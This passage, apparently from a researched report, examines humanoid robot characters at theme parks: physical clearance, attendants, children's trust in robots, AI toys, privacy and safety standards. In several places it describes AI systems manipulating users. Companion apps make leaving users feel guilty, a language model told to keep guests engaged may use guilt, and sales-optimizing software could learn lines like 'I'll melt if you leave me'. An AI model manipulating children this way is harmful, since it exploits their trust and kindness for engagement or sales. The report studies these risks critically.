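If a robot walks the wrong way at 0.5 metres a second and an attendant needs two seconds to notice and stop it, the robot travels one metre. Adding 0.7 metres for a raised leg and 0.5 for a child's arm gives a clearance of 2.2 metres. If the robot might also fall towards the audience, its height should replace the length of its leg, which increases the clearance to 2.8 metres for a robot 1.3 metres tall, about the size of a G1.

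A cordon can fail even if everyone stays behind it. A rope marks a boundary for adults, but it won't stop a toddler from walking under it or a humanoid from walking through it. A solid fence stops both, but if it is too close, the robot could trap a child against it. People at the back may push forwards for a better view and press the smallest children against the fence. A raised stage keeps visitors out more gently, provided the robot can't fall off the edge.

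Many operators take weaker precautions. An amusement park manager, interviewed by 中国新闻周刊 under the pseudonym Huang Nan, said that most shows either keep the robot on a stage or put up tape and post an attendant. Some limit the age and height of visitors who interact with it. Huang said that anyone who can afford a robot can enter the business, and that operators don't know what would count as compliance because there is no common standard. He complained, in essence, that these practices all depend on self-discipline.

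A queue can largely replace a barrier when visitors come to meet a character. An attendant lets one family forward at a time and keeps everyone else back. The microphone then picks up fewer voices, the model is less likely to confuse one child with another, and the robot has a clear route out. The attendant can also mention, for example, that the next visitor is a frightened three-year-old. Queues are harder to use with a character that wanders. According to Disney Tourist Blog, Disney's staff keep a perimeter around its BDX droids as they move, and the writer expected staff to keep Olaf even further from guests.

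### Attendants and stop buttons

Huang's park trains all its staff, has four regular operators, and assigns both an operator and a safety attendant to every performance. It bans large, fast movements while the robot is interacting with children, and staff clear people away before any big movement in a show. Having a separate safety attendant is sensible because the operator has to watch the robot and its controls, which leaves little attention for a child approaching from behind.

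An attendant with a stop button can't reliably interrupt a kick. A person waiting for a signal takes about a quarter of a second to respond. If the robot takes another tenth of a second to react, a foot moving at 3 metres a second travels about a metre in the meantime. Someone who first has to recognise an unexpected danger may need a second or more, and by then the kick is over. The button is useful for stopping slower problems, such as a robot walking off its route, and for preventing a second blow.

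It is safer to require continuous permission for big movements. Industrial robots often have an enabling switch, which lets the robot move only while a person holds it in. An attendant at a show could hold such a switch during the kicks and release it as soon as a child crossed the line. The attendant would still take a fraction of a second to react, but letting go through distraction would only pause the show, whereas forgetting to press a stop button would leave the robot running. For a two-legged robot, releasing the switch should bring both feet to the floor instead of cutting the power.

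Staff need to know how to stop the robot without grabbing it. Zwiezen reported in March 2026 that three employees of a Californian hot pot restaurant had to restrain a dancing robot that wouldn't stop. Grabbing a moving robot puts people's hands near its joints and, in a hot pot restaurant, near boiling soup. Each employee who works beside a robot should practise stopping it, moving visitors back and finding the release that frees a trapped finger.

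A remote operator sees less than an attendant. The camera may not cover the floor behind the robot, and the video is delayed. A robot moving at 0.5 metres a second travels 10 cm during a 0.2-second delay, before the operator has begun to react. A remote operator can choose lines and gestures well enough, but is badly placed to be the only person watching for children.

### How many robots one person can supervise

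Engineers estimate how many robots a person can handle with a measure called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich set it out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003):

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Here NT, the neglect time, is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and IT, the interaction time, is how long the operator then spends on it. If a character can manage alone for 18 seconds and then needs 6 seconds of help, the fan-out is four. *Field Trial for Simultaneous Teleoperation of Mobile Social Robots* (Glas, Kanda and colleagues, 2009) describes a system that reached the same number in practice, with one operator running four robots that moved around and talked to people in a shopping mall.

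Fan-out is an average, but safety depends on the moments when two or more robots need help at once. In the example, each robot needs the operator a quarter of the time. If those periods are independent, at least two robots need attention at once 6% of the time with two robots, 16% with three and 26% with four. The true figures are probably higher, because a busy afternoon increases demand on all the robots together. A child waiting for a late reply may only get bored, but a child with her hand in a joint needs the operator immediately.

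At the Galaxy park, which claims that one person can direct 100 dancing robots, that person starts and stops a fixed show rather than watching 100 encounters with visitors. A language model can let one operator handle conversations through more robots by answering ordinary questions and leaving the operator to deal with distress and confusion. It doesn't reduce the number of people needed on the floor. Whenever a robot can walk or swing its arms within reach of children, a venue should give it its own attendant, whose only task is to watch the people around it.

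## Trust, persuasion and attachment in children

An attendant can see a child reach for a robot's arm, but not whether the child believes the robot or will do what it asks. Trust can keep the child safe, for example when a character asks her to step back from the stage. It can also make her easier to sell to, or keep her beside the robot when she would rather leave.

### What counts as manipulation

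*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. The definition needs a small change for young children, who may not recognise an influence even when nobody hides it. A robot character manipulates a child when it gets her to do something by exploiting a weakness, such as guilt, fear or misplaced trust, instead of giving her a reason she can weigh.

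Suppose a girl is about to leave a robot snowman. If the robot says, "The parade starts in five minutes, and you can see it from the bridge," that is persuasion, because she and her parents can check the reason and decide. "I need to get back to my ice palace" is honest pretence. It is false, but the adults know it is part of a story, and the girl loses nothing by believing it. If the robot mishears her goodbye and asks another question, she may stay out of politeness, which is accidental influence. "I'll melt if you leave me" is manipulation, because it uses her kindness to get her to stay.

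The same fiction can be used for pretend play or for manipulation. A robot snowman can be afraid of melting in a story, but that fear shouldn't affect how long a family stays or what it buys. An accidental fault can also become manipulation, as when an operator learns that the robot's failure to say goodbye keeps families near the gift shop and decides not to fix it.

A language model can produce a manipulative line without anyone asking for one. If it is instructed to keep guests engaged, it may use guilt, because people often use guilt this way in the text it learned from. The operator is still responsible for finding and removing such lines.

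### Whether children believe what a robot tells them

*A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021) separates competency trust from social trust. Competency trust is the belief that a robot is capable or reliable, and so its answers are worth accepting. Social trust is the belief that the robot will keep its word, for example by keeping a secret.

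Researchers often test competency trust in preschool children with a naming game. One speaker names familiar objects correctly, while another makes obvious mistakes, such as calling a cup a ball. Each then gives a different name for an object the child has never seen, and the child chooses which name to believe.

Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a robot and a person playing a game. The children tended to believe whichever speaker had been right before, and to favour the robot when both had been right. In an experiment summarised in *Preschoolers and competent robot* (Huang, 2023), five-year-olds preferred to learn from a competent robot than from an incompetent person, while three-year-olds had no preference. The results were similar for a humanoid robot and one shaped like a truck.

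Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, tested 120 children aged three to five in Singapore. Each child watched either a robot or an adult name familiar objects correctly or incorrectly. The younger children were more willing to accept new names from an inaccurate adult than from an inaccurate robot. In all three experiments, the researchers scripted what the robot said.

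Preschoolers evidently don't believe everything a robot says, but they can only catch mistakes about things they already know. A four-year-old can tell that a robot is wrong when it calls a cup a ball, but she may not know whether the toilets are behind the castle. If a character correctly names everyone in her favourite film, she may then trust its directions.

Older children may repeat a robot's answer even when they could work out the right one. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a school near Plymouth, England. Each child said aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. Twenty-one children answered alone, and 22 answered after three scripted Nao robots, each 58 cm tall. In 12 of the 18 rounds, all three robots gave the same wrong answer.

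In those rounds, children answered correctly about 87% of the time alone and about 75% of the time with the robots. When children with the robots answered wrongly, they chose the robots' line 74% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had guessed between the two wrong lines. They therefore gave the robots' wrong answer in nearly one round in five. In the same test with 60 adults, three people giving wrong answers swayed the participants, but three robots did not.

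The experiment didn't test children alongside other children, so it doesn't show whether robots are more or less persuasive than classmates. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have deferred to the adult in charge, who made eye contact with the robots and called them Snap, Crackle and Pop. Theme park staff do much the same when they talk to a character as if it were alive.

In the original version of this test, which was done with adults, conformity fell sharply when even one member of the group gave a different answer. Writers could apply this to a trio such as the Anzellans by having one character disagree with the others, or by having the characters ask for the child's opinion first.

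### Why the experiments give unclear answers

Stower and colleagues combined 20 experiments on how children's trust and liking depend on a robot's appearance and behaviour. A hidden person operated the robot in 13 of them. The median session lasted 17 minutes, and only two experiments followed children over repeated sessions. The researchers last searched for studies in January 2020, so their results don't cover robots that use recent language models.

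Human-like features had no clear overall effect on competency trust or social trust when the two were analysed separately. When they were analysed together, children had slightly less competency trust in the more human-like robots. This may be because a human-like robot raises expectations that it fails to meet.

Most of the experiments were too small to detect a modest effect. A common approximation for the number of children needed is:

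n ≈ 16/d²

Here n is the number of children needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of d standard deviations. The average effect on social trust was about d = 0.18, which requires roughly 490 children in each group. Studies that compared separate groups had an average sample of 34, which gave them about an 11% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

*What Thats Not a Chair!* compared children's trust in a reliable robot with their trust in one that made mistakes. A person operated the robots. The study found no consistent difference among 17 children aged three to five, but 17 is too few to conclude that mistakes don't affect trust.

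A robot's mistakes can also lead a child to move closer to it. *Calling for Backup* (2026) describes how children responded to repeated errors by a robot that a person secretly controlled. One child repeated the command in a longer form, moved closer to the robot, became frustrated after the third error and looked around for the researcher.

### Fairness, feelings and secrets

A child who believes that a robot has feelings may think she owes it something. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) tested this in *"Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now"*. Ninety children aged 9, 12 or 15 each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot operated by a hidden person. A researcher then interrupted a guessing game and put the robot in a closet, while it objected that this was unfair and said it was scared of the dark.

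In interviews afterwards, most children said that Robovie was intelligent, had feelings, could be a friend and could be trusted with secrets. They believed people should treat it fairly and not harm it psychologically. But they accepted that people could buy and sell it, and did not think it should vote or be paid. The 15-year-olds were less likely than the younger children to see it as a social and moral being.

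The researchers wrote Robovie's protest to raise these questions. No group saw the robot go without protesting, so the experiment can't show how much the protest influenced the children. It does show that many children will take a robot's side after 15 minutes with it, even at an age when they know it is a machine.

Children may also judge a robot by what adults say about it. In *The Minds That Matter*, researchers showed children pictures of humanoid robots and described each as having a mind, a heart or a body. The children rated robots with any of these mental capacities as better sources of information and better social partners than a robot without them. A character that claims to have feelings might therefore also seem more reliable about facts, although children may respond differently when the claim comes from the robot rather than an adult.

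Dogan and colleagues cite studies in which children shared sensitive personal information with humanoid robots. Such disclosures could help adults notice a child in distress, but they also raise ethical concerns. According to Stower and colleagues, comparisons of robot and human interviewers often find no consistent difference. Two of these comparisons used Kaspar, a human-operated robot, to interview children aged seven to nine, with 21 children in one study and 20 in the other.

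In another study in the meta-analysis, 75 children aged 8 to 11 talked to a Nao robot that ran without an operator, and they shared less intimate information when it behaved energetically. Children may therefore confide less in an energetic park character than in a calm one, though some will confide in any character they love.

If a child asks "Can you keep a secret?", the character shouldn't promise to, because the system may be recording her and staff may need to act on what she says. It could say "You can tell me, but I might need to ask a helper", which is honest and still suits a friendly character.

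### Toys driven by language models

In recent studies, children have talked to language models in plush toys or on screens. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study of children in their first five years. Researchers filmed 14 children at London children's centres as they played with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio, and then interviewed each child and a parent.

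Some children hugged and kissed the toy and said they loved it. When a five-year-old told it "I love you", the toy answered "please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, called itself "a happy little bot" and suggested they keep having fun.

Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, warned that children may tell such a toy about their feelings instead of an adult, and then get comfort from neither. She added that their affection for the toy might simply reflect a vivid imagination. The study had no comparison group with ordinary soft toys, which children also hug and kiss, so it can't show how much of the affection came from the conversation.

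*Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes eight children at the University of Washington who became frustrated with AI toys. The children, aged 6 to 11, played with Gabbo and two other Curio toys in October 2025. To stop a toy talking, they had to say "go to sleep". One boy tried "Go to bed" and other variations, and later complained that the toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times".

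The toys also kept directing children to the company's mobile app, which two boys described as advertising. The toys stayed friendly when children insulted them, and often apologised. One girl was disappointed that her toy had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to talk to the children at any time.

In a larger study, *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) asked 76 children aged seven to nine to design talking versions of their own toys. A small language model wrote the toys' replies, and the children talked or typed to it on school computers. Of the 68 children whose conversations the researchers analysed, 24 tested the toy's affection or friendship with questions such as "Do you like me?" and "Do you trust me?", 36 tested its memory, and 19 told it something false to see whether it would agree.

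Xiao and colleagues found 58 episodes, involving 30 children, in which a toy did not behave as the child expected. In 36 of these episodes, the toy forgot something or contradicted its established identity. Children nearly always responded to these lapses by correcting or reminding it. They seemed to want a consistent character and were willing to help maintain one. But they had designed the toys themselves, in a course that included lessons on AI mistakes, so they may have been more inclined than park visitors to question what the toys said.

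*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review of how children treat chatbots as human, found that the most commonly reported outcome was forming social ties, which appeared in 20 studies. These ties ranged from deep emotional attachment to a practical partnership. Because this is a count of studies, it does not measure what share of children become attached.

### How a park character could exploit trust

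The simplest commercial use of a child's trust is to sell her something. A character could tell her "Ask Dad to take me home!" while standing beside a shelf of dolls. The American Psychological Association's task force on advertising concluded in 2004 that most children under seven or eight don't recognise that an advertisement is trying to persuade them. Persuasion is harder to recognise when it comes from a character, because the child thinks she is talking to a friend. A language model can also adapt the suggestion to her, for example by mentioning the birthday she has just told it about.

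Software could find lines that exploit children even if nobody writes a sales pitch. Suppose 1,000 families a day meet a character, and the software gives each family one of two farewells at random. 5% of families buy a doll after a plain goodbye, and 8% do after "Don't forget to take me home!" Within two days, the difference would be too large to plausibly be due to chance, and software designed to increase sales would start using the second line more often. Operators can prevent this by not using sales or visit length to choose what a character says to children.

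A character can also keep a child talking by asking one more question, offering another game or promising a surprise. This could be risky in a crowd, since a child who stays behind may lose sight of her family. The character should let her go if she turns away or says anything like goodbye, rather than require an exact phrase as the Curio toys did.

Some companion chatbots, which are apps that offer friendship or romance, are known to make users feel guilty for leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that nearly a quarter of users of three apps said goodbye before leaving, and that some apps responded with an emotional appeal. Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing, did not do this, so developers can evidently avoid it. The study did not look at children, but Robovie's protest suggests that children would also respond to a robot that says it doesn't want to be left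 alone.

Claims of friendship are harder to judge because children ask for them. In Xiao and colleagues' study, about 2.4% of the children's messages tested the toy's affection or its relationship with them. At that rate, a robot with 1,500 exchanges a day would receive about 37 such messages. A refusal like Gabbo's could hurt a child. Replying "You're my best friend, and I'm lonely without you" makes her responsible for a machine. The robot could instead say "I love meeting explorers like you!", which is warm, suits the character and places no demands on her.

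A child may form a relationship with a robot that remembers her from earlier meetings. According to *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026), children may start to see AI as a social being if it answers them aloud, remembers things about them and talks about emotions. Some robots at Galaxy Robot Park in Seoul reportedly already remember returning visitors. A child might be delighted that a character remembers her name, but may also conclude it has been thinking about her since her last visit.

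A character that remembers accurately can also hurt a child. It might ask about a grandfather who has died since the family's last visit, or repeat something a boy said in private. Dangol and colleagues gave children an unfinished comic in which a toy reveals a child's secret to the family. One boy drew himself throwing the toy in the rubbish, and a girl decided never to tell it a secret again.

In another of these comics, the toy forgets the child's friends and offers to extend its memory for a monthly fee. One girl accepted the toy's explanation but questioned whether she had to pay $4.99 a month. The researchers invented the situation, but it shows how a child might bargain with a character over a price set by a company.

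A venue can avoid most of these problems by deleting the character's memory of each family when the family leaves. If the venue offers memory between visits, parents should choose what the character remembers and be able to delete it. A favourite colour is enough for a warm greeting, and it reveals little if the character mentions it to the wrong child.

### Recorded voices and images

A system could recognise a returning child by scanning her ticket or wristband, or by comparing her face or voice with stored data. A ticket is less intrusive if it carries only a random number, but an annual pass may link the conversation to her name, address and parents' payment card. A leak of face or voice data is harder to remedy because she can't replace her face or voice as her family could replace a ticket.

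In January 2026, *Wired* reported a data leak from Bondu, an AI plush toy. Two security researchers found that anyone with a Google account could log in to a company website and read children's conversations with the toy. The site exposed more than 50,000 chat transcripts, along with details such as children's names, birth dates and family members' names. The company took the site offline soon after the researchers reported the fault, and said it had found no evidence that anyone else had gained access.

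If a public robot's 1,500 daily exchanges came from conversations of five exchanges each, it would also record 50,000 conversations in about five and a half months. Most would reveal less than Bondu's records, because a visitor who talks for two minutes needn't give a name or birthday. Linking the conversations to tickets or earlier visits would remove much of that protection.

A robot's cameras and microphones also pick up people who never chose to talk to it, including children whose parents haven't agreed to any recording. This is harder to avoid when the robot walks through a crowd than when it stays in a booth, where the venue can put a sign at the entrance. Developers can reduce the problem by processing images on the robot and keeping only the data it needs at that moment, such as the distance to the nearest person.

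Deleting a recording may not be enough if a company has already used it to train a model, because models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. The guide robot Xiaoxin, for example, sends data from each day's work back into training. A venue should therefore keep children's conversations out of training unless their parents have separately agreed to that use.

Many parents in the Cambridge study worried about what the toy might be recording and where the company would store the recordings. The researchers found that the privacy practices of many AI toys were unclear or lacked important details, so even a careful parent would have struggled to find the answers.

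### Enjoyment, learning and pretence

Trust in a robot can also benefit a child. The children who used the *ELLA* robot at home learned new words, and most said they liked it. Most of the parents and educators in the Cambridge study thought AI toys could help children develop communication skills. In the consultation *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, people who work in early-years education also saw a possible role for the toys in language development, despite their fears about privacy and safeguarding.

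Vollmer and colleagues point out that conforming to a robot can be useful in health care or education. In a park, a familiar character might persuade a frightened child to follow staff during an evacuation. Staff would have to control what the character says, because the child's trust would also make a wrong direction more dangerous.

Children can enjoy a pretence without being fooled by it. One boy in Dangol and colleagues' sessions found it "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12". He also called the toy evil, and when it denied this, he asked whether an evil person would say the same thing. Costumed performers have long claimed to be children's friends, and banning all such claims would spoil a pretence that many families understand and enjoy.

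Too much literal honesty can also spoil a child's game. When a three-year-old in the Cambridge study offered Gabbo an imaginary present, it said "I can't open the present" and changed the subject. A character could accept the present and still answer truthfully if a child sincerely asks whether it is alive. For example, it could say "I'm a robot snowman, and people built me" without ending the game.

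### From homes and laboratories to a park

The clearest difference between a companion at home and a character at a park is how long a child spends with each. A child who talks to a toy for 20 minutes a day spends about 122 hours with it in a year. Three two-minute meetings with a park character total six minutes, about 1/1,200 of that time. Findings about dependence on companions are therefore weak evidence about the effects of a single meeting, unless the character also talks to the child through an app or a toy at home.

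Short laboratory sessions are a closer match for park encounters. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* notes that novelty may have increased children's interest in the robot in the video experiment. That is a weakness of the experiment, but it also makes it more like a park visit, because a family that goes once a year will find the robot a novelty every time. The child may also arrive with years of affection for the character from films and books, unlike a child meeting an unfamiliar Nao robot in a laboratory.

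None of these studies tested a famous robot character at a theme park, so the last column of the table is a judgement.

| Finding elsewhere | What differs at a park | Likely effect at a park |
|---|---|---|
| Children repeated three robots' wrong answers | A parent is often present, and the characters may be famous | Weaker if a parent disagrees, but possibly strong for a well-loved group |
| Children told robots private things | Other visitors can hear, and the meeting is short | Fewer secrets, but more people may hear them |
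| Children said they loved a talking toy | They can't take the robot home, but may already love the character | Less attachment to the robot itself, but strong reactions to what it says |
| Toys missed children's requests to stop | The hall is noisier, but the child can walk away | More missed requests, with less effect on most children |
| Children thought a robot deserved fair treatment after 15 minutes | The meeting lasts only a minute or two | Guilt at parting is still plausible, especially for younger children |

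Parks could study children's attachment to robot characters more quickly than laboratories can, because they have so many visitors. If 1,000 children a day met a character and a quarter of their families agreed to take part, a park could recruit two groups of 490 in four days. Researchers could compare two harmless farewells, such as "Goodbye, friend!" and "Goodbye, explorer!", and record whether children left readily and whether they thought the robot would miss them. A week later, researchers could call parents to ask whether the child still talked about the robot or worried about it. An outside ethics board should approve the lines first, and the park's sales staff should not see individual families' results.

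## Safety standards and law

A standard is a technical document that a committee of engineers, manufacturers and other specialists has agreed on. Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Laws are binding but often leave the technical detail to standards. Every standard and law has a scope, meaning the machines and places it covers, and a robot character can fall outside rules that seem designed for it.

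A theme park might buy a two-legged humanoid robot 1.3 metres tall, dress it as a pirate, and connect it to a language model that writes its speech and chooses its gestures. Children could walk up and talk to it. Some rules would apply to the robot's body and others to its words or recordings. One important European law would cover the same robot in a museum but perhaps not in the park.

### The standard for service robots

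ISO 13482, an international standard for robots that serve people outside factories, is the closest fit for robot characters. ISO (2014) wrote the current edition for "personal care robots". It covers physical contact with people, but ISO cautioned when it published the edition that no complete, internationally recognised data existed on the impacts that cause pain or injury.

In June 2026, ISO still listed *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* as a final draft awaiting approval, a stage it had recorded in July 2025. The 2014 edition remains current until ISO publishes this replacement. The revision covers service robots in both personal and commercial use, a description that fits a robot pirate in a theme park better than the 2014 edition's term "personal care" does.

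ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) is an earlier draft of the revision, circulated for comment. For most hazards, it follows the usual order of design first and warnings last, and adds a step for checking the result. It has clauses on collisions, loss of balance, physical contact during interaction, decisions the robot makes by itself, data privacy, unauthorised use, and controlling several robots from one device.

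The draft relies on two older standards, one for how fast people approach machines and one for body dimensions. Under a footnote to these standards, developers who use the numbers must consider whether they suit the intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". A developer who assumes that everyone approaches at an adult's walking pace would therefore have to justify that assumption, but the footnote gives no speed for a running child.

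The draft's definitions also leave much to the manufacturer. The draft defines a "hazardous force" as one that creates an unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how many newtons that is. It defines "allowed contact" as whatever contact the manufacturer permits. If the pirate's manufacturer has not permitted hugs, a language model that offers a child one is inviting a use of the robot that nobody has assessed.

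None of the draft's clause headings concerns what a robot says. The clauses on mental stress and autonomous decisions come closest. A developer could reasonably treat "Come here!" as an autonomous action, since it moves a child towards the robot. A false statement about the nearest exit is harder to fit under either heading.

### Standards for robots among workers

The best-developed robot standards are written for places closed to the public. ISO 10218-1, the main standard for industrial robots, excludes service robots in places open to the public, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). It also excludes uses that involve lifting people. A park can borrow its methods, but a claim that the pirate "meets ISO 10218" would be little evidence that it is safe around children.

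ISO 25785-1 will cover robots that need active control to stay upright, which is the pirate's most obvious physical problem. But ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits the standard to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator entirely controls, so the standard would not cover a character steered like Disney's Olaf, for both reasons.

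For robots used elsewhere, ISO points to standards such as ISO 13482. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* notes that ISO 13482 was not designed for two-legged walking. The 2024 draft revision includes clauses on stability, but the IEEE study group's doubts about measuring balance with ordinary failure rates would still apply. Prather writes in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that no current standard fully addresses the risks of dynamic balance. Humanoids that carry loads near trained workers may get their own balance standard before humanoids that perform among young children.

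Robot Today recommends TR R15.108, a North American technical report that sets out a way to analyse the hazards of legged robots, including falls. The report is guidance, not a requirement. A park's engineers could use it to question a manufacturer about falls, then extend the analysis themselves to cover crowds and children.

Two other projects are unlikely to help the pirate soon. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* describes a working draft of rules common to industrial and service robots. The service robots are for people of "any age or ability", but the draft excludes those that ISO 13482 already covers. BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026) is a draft for robots in homes.

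### An American standard for entertainment robots

UL 3300, *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2024), is an American and Canadian standard. It covers commercial robots that can keep operating without a trained person stepping in, except to set up or start the robot. The pirate therefore seems to be covered if software controls it, but a character that needs a puppeteer throughout seems not to be.

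According to UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces*, the standard classifies robots by height and mass, and sets speed limits and requirements for detecting and avoiding objects for each class. Robots must signal their presence and path visibly and audibly. Grasping arms must not trap anyone, so a robot pirate that hugs people would need arms that a child can easily push open.

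UL 3300 also requires designers to consider people at greater risk because of their age, and the robot must respond appropriately when they do something unexpected. This addresses children more directly than the footnote in ISO's draft. However, it is difficult to decide which response is appropriate. If a boy hangs from the pirate robot's arm, stopping the motors might protect his fingers but also make the robot fall on him.

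### Standards for rides

Theme parks have detailed safety standards, but engineers wrote them mainly for machines that carry people. In the United States, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Design of Amusement Rides and Devices* (2026), known as F2291, has sections on restraints and acceleration, and an appendix on riders under 48 inches (1.22 metres) tall. Its sections on fences, gates, operator controls and safety-related control systems would be more useful for the pirate. Whether the pirate counts as an "amusement device" depends on the standard's definitions and on the local inspector.

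The European counterpart is EN 13814. CEN's *EN 13814-1:2019+A1:2024* (2024) covers design and allows designers to use it for any "similar structural or passenger carrying amusement device" it doesn't mention. A walking robot character is not a structure and doesn't carry passengers, so this provision hardly applies to it.

The second part of EN 13814 is more useful because it concerns people. BSI's *Safety of amusement rides and amusement devices* lists its audience as controllers, operators, attendants and inspection bodies. CEN's *SIST EN 13814-2:2019* (2019) covers choosing and training staff, trial operation, the attendant's duties and independent inspection. According to CEN-CENELEC's *The new EN 13814 series brings about safer amusement devices* (2019), the standards also give recommendations on risks from visitors' own behaviour. After a robot kicked a girl in Xiangyang, her family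 complained, among other things, that there was no attendant. A park can adopt these parts of the standard without deciding whether a robot is a ride.

### China's humanoid standards

China's industry ministry released a national system of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI on 28 February 2026. According to Robot Today, its six parts cover shared terms, AI computing, components, complete machines, safety and ethics, and applications. More than 120 institutions and companies helped write it, including Unitree, which makes the G1.

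The system grades a robot's intelligence from level 1 to level 5, and the grade stays the same wherever the robot is used. North American standards instead assess a particular use, so the same robot needs a new assessment when its task or surroundings change. The North American approach makes more sense for robot characters, because a humanoid that is safe on a raised stage may hit a child when it makes the same gesture beside a queue.

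The Chinese system covers vision-language-action models and their training data, which most robot standards do not cover. Its safety part includes directives to give people priority in public spaces. Robot Today lists the system's uses as manufacturing, hazardous environments, health care, care for older people and household service. The list omits shows, although several of the known accidents involving children happened at shows in China. The system is a framework, so the limits a manufacturer has to meet will depend on the individual standards within it.

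The table sets out what each standard offers for the pirate.

| Standard | Latest known status | Does it cover the pirate? | Children and contact | Generated speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Current edition, under revision | Probably | Covers contact, but had no recognised impact data to draw on | Not mentioned in its scope |
| ISO 13482 revision | Final draft in approval, June 2026 | Very probably | Clauses on collision and contact; a footnote on children in the 2024 draft | No clause heading in the 2024 draft |
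| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Published February 2025 | No | Excludes the public of all ages | Not mentioned in its scope |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft, June 2026 | No | Excludes non-industrial use | Not mentioned in its scope |
| UL 3300 | Published May 2024 | Yes, if it needs no operator | Requires a suitable response to people vulnerable because of age | Not mentioned in its scope |
| ASTM F2291-26 | Published July 2026 | Unclear | Mostly concerns riders, including small ones | No section heading |
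| EN 13814 | Published 2019, design part amended 2024 | Unclear | Staff duties and visitors' behaviour | Not mentioned in its scope |
| China's humanoid system | Released February 2026 | In part | Priority for people in public spaces | Covers AI models, with no known rule on replies to children |

### Criticism of the ISO revision

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean research institute, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that the ISO 13482 revision leaves the hardest problems unsolved. Lee acknowledges that the revision covers hazards, risk assessment and intended uses, but says it lacks binding criteria, test methods and enforcement for hazards that arise between a person and a robot. The robot changes what the person does, which then changes what the robot senses and does next.

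Lee is discussing robots in homes, but a robot pirate among children poses the same problem. For example, it could wave, prompting a girl to run towards it, and then step back into her brother. Someone testing the robot alone would find nothing wrong with the wave or the step. Lee also asks whose way of walking should be the baseline for normal behaviour, and observes that the older adults who would use care robots are not systematically represented in the groups writing the standard. Nobody in the interview raises the same question about small children, but it applies to them at least as strongly.

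Lee's criticism is partly right. ISO (2020) had already published a separate report of test methods for ISO 13482, some of them suitable for every type of personal care robot, and the 2024 draft contains examples for testing braking distance. But these tests are guidance and mostly examine the machine. The complaint about enforcement is weaker, because enforcing any ISO standard is the job of regulators and courts. ISO's committee does not appear to have replied to Lee in public.

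Research may not fill the gap quickly. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most concerned physical safety, with less work on standards, cybersecurity and social questions. Prather argues that standards should guide a humanoid's behaviour as well as its hardware, because people form emotional expectations of it. For a character that talks, this would mean testing whole encounters, including what a child does after each reply.

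### European machinery law

The EU's Machinery Regulation sets safety requirements that manufacturers must meet before selling a machine or putting it into use. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to AIPlusInfo's *Introduction to Robot Safety Standards*.

A robot is a machine, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) does not apply to "specific equipment for use in fairgrounds or amusement parks". The older directive, in the version published by the European Union (2019), contains the same exclusion, so January's change does not affect this gap.

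Whether the exclusion applies depends largely on how the word "specific" is interpreted. A character that a company designs and builds for its own parks probably qualifies as specific equipment. An ordinary humanoid that anyone can buy seems less likely to qualify, even if a park dresses it as a character. A regulator or court would have to settle the question. The exclusion would not apply in a museum or shop.

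Where the regulation applies, it can also reach the venue. Someone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use counts as its manufacturer. Changing a purchased machine can have a similar effect, even if the change is only to software. The European Union calls this a substantial modification when three conditions hold:

1. The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
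2. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that involve altering its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the part it affects. Adding a language model only for speech might not meet the third condition. Letting the model control when the robot walks could well meet it if the robot then needs new sensors to keep it away from children.

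The regulation also touches on speech, which most of the standards do not. The safety requirements in Annex III include an ergonomics rule for machines whose behaviour can evolve by itself. These machines must respond to people adequately and appropriately, in words as well as gestures, and make their planned actions clear to operators. The rule is mainly meant to reduce strain on people who work with the machine, so it would be hard to justify using it as a general standard for what a robot character tells children.

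A company may display a noncompliant machine at a trade fair or similar demonstration if a visible sign makes the noncompliance clear, but the company must take adequate measures to protect people. This exception would help a company show an unfinished character to the industry, but not test it on paying families for a season.

If the exclusion applies to the pirate, national amusement park rules, which vary between countries, cover some of the same risks as machinery law. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, may cover some of the others. It applies to products that consumers are likely to use, including as part of a service, and requires companies to consider risks to children and any ability of the product to learn. Its requirements for moving parts are much less detailed than those in machinery law.

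### The AI Act and sales talk

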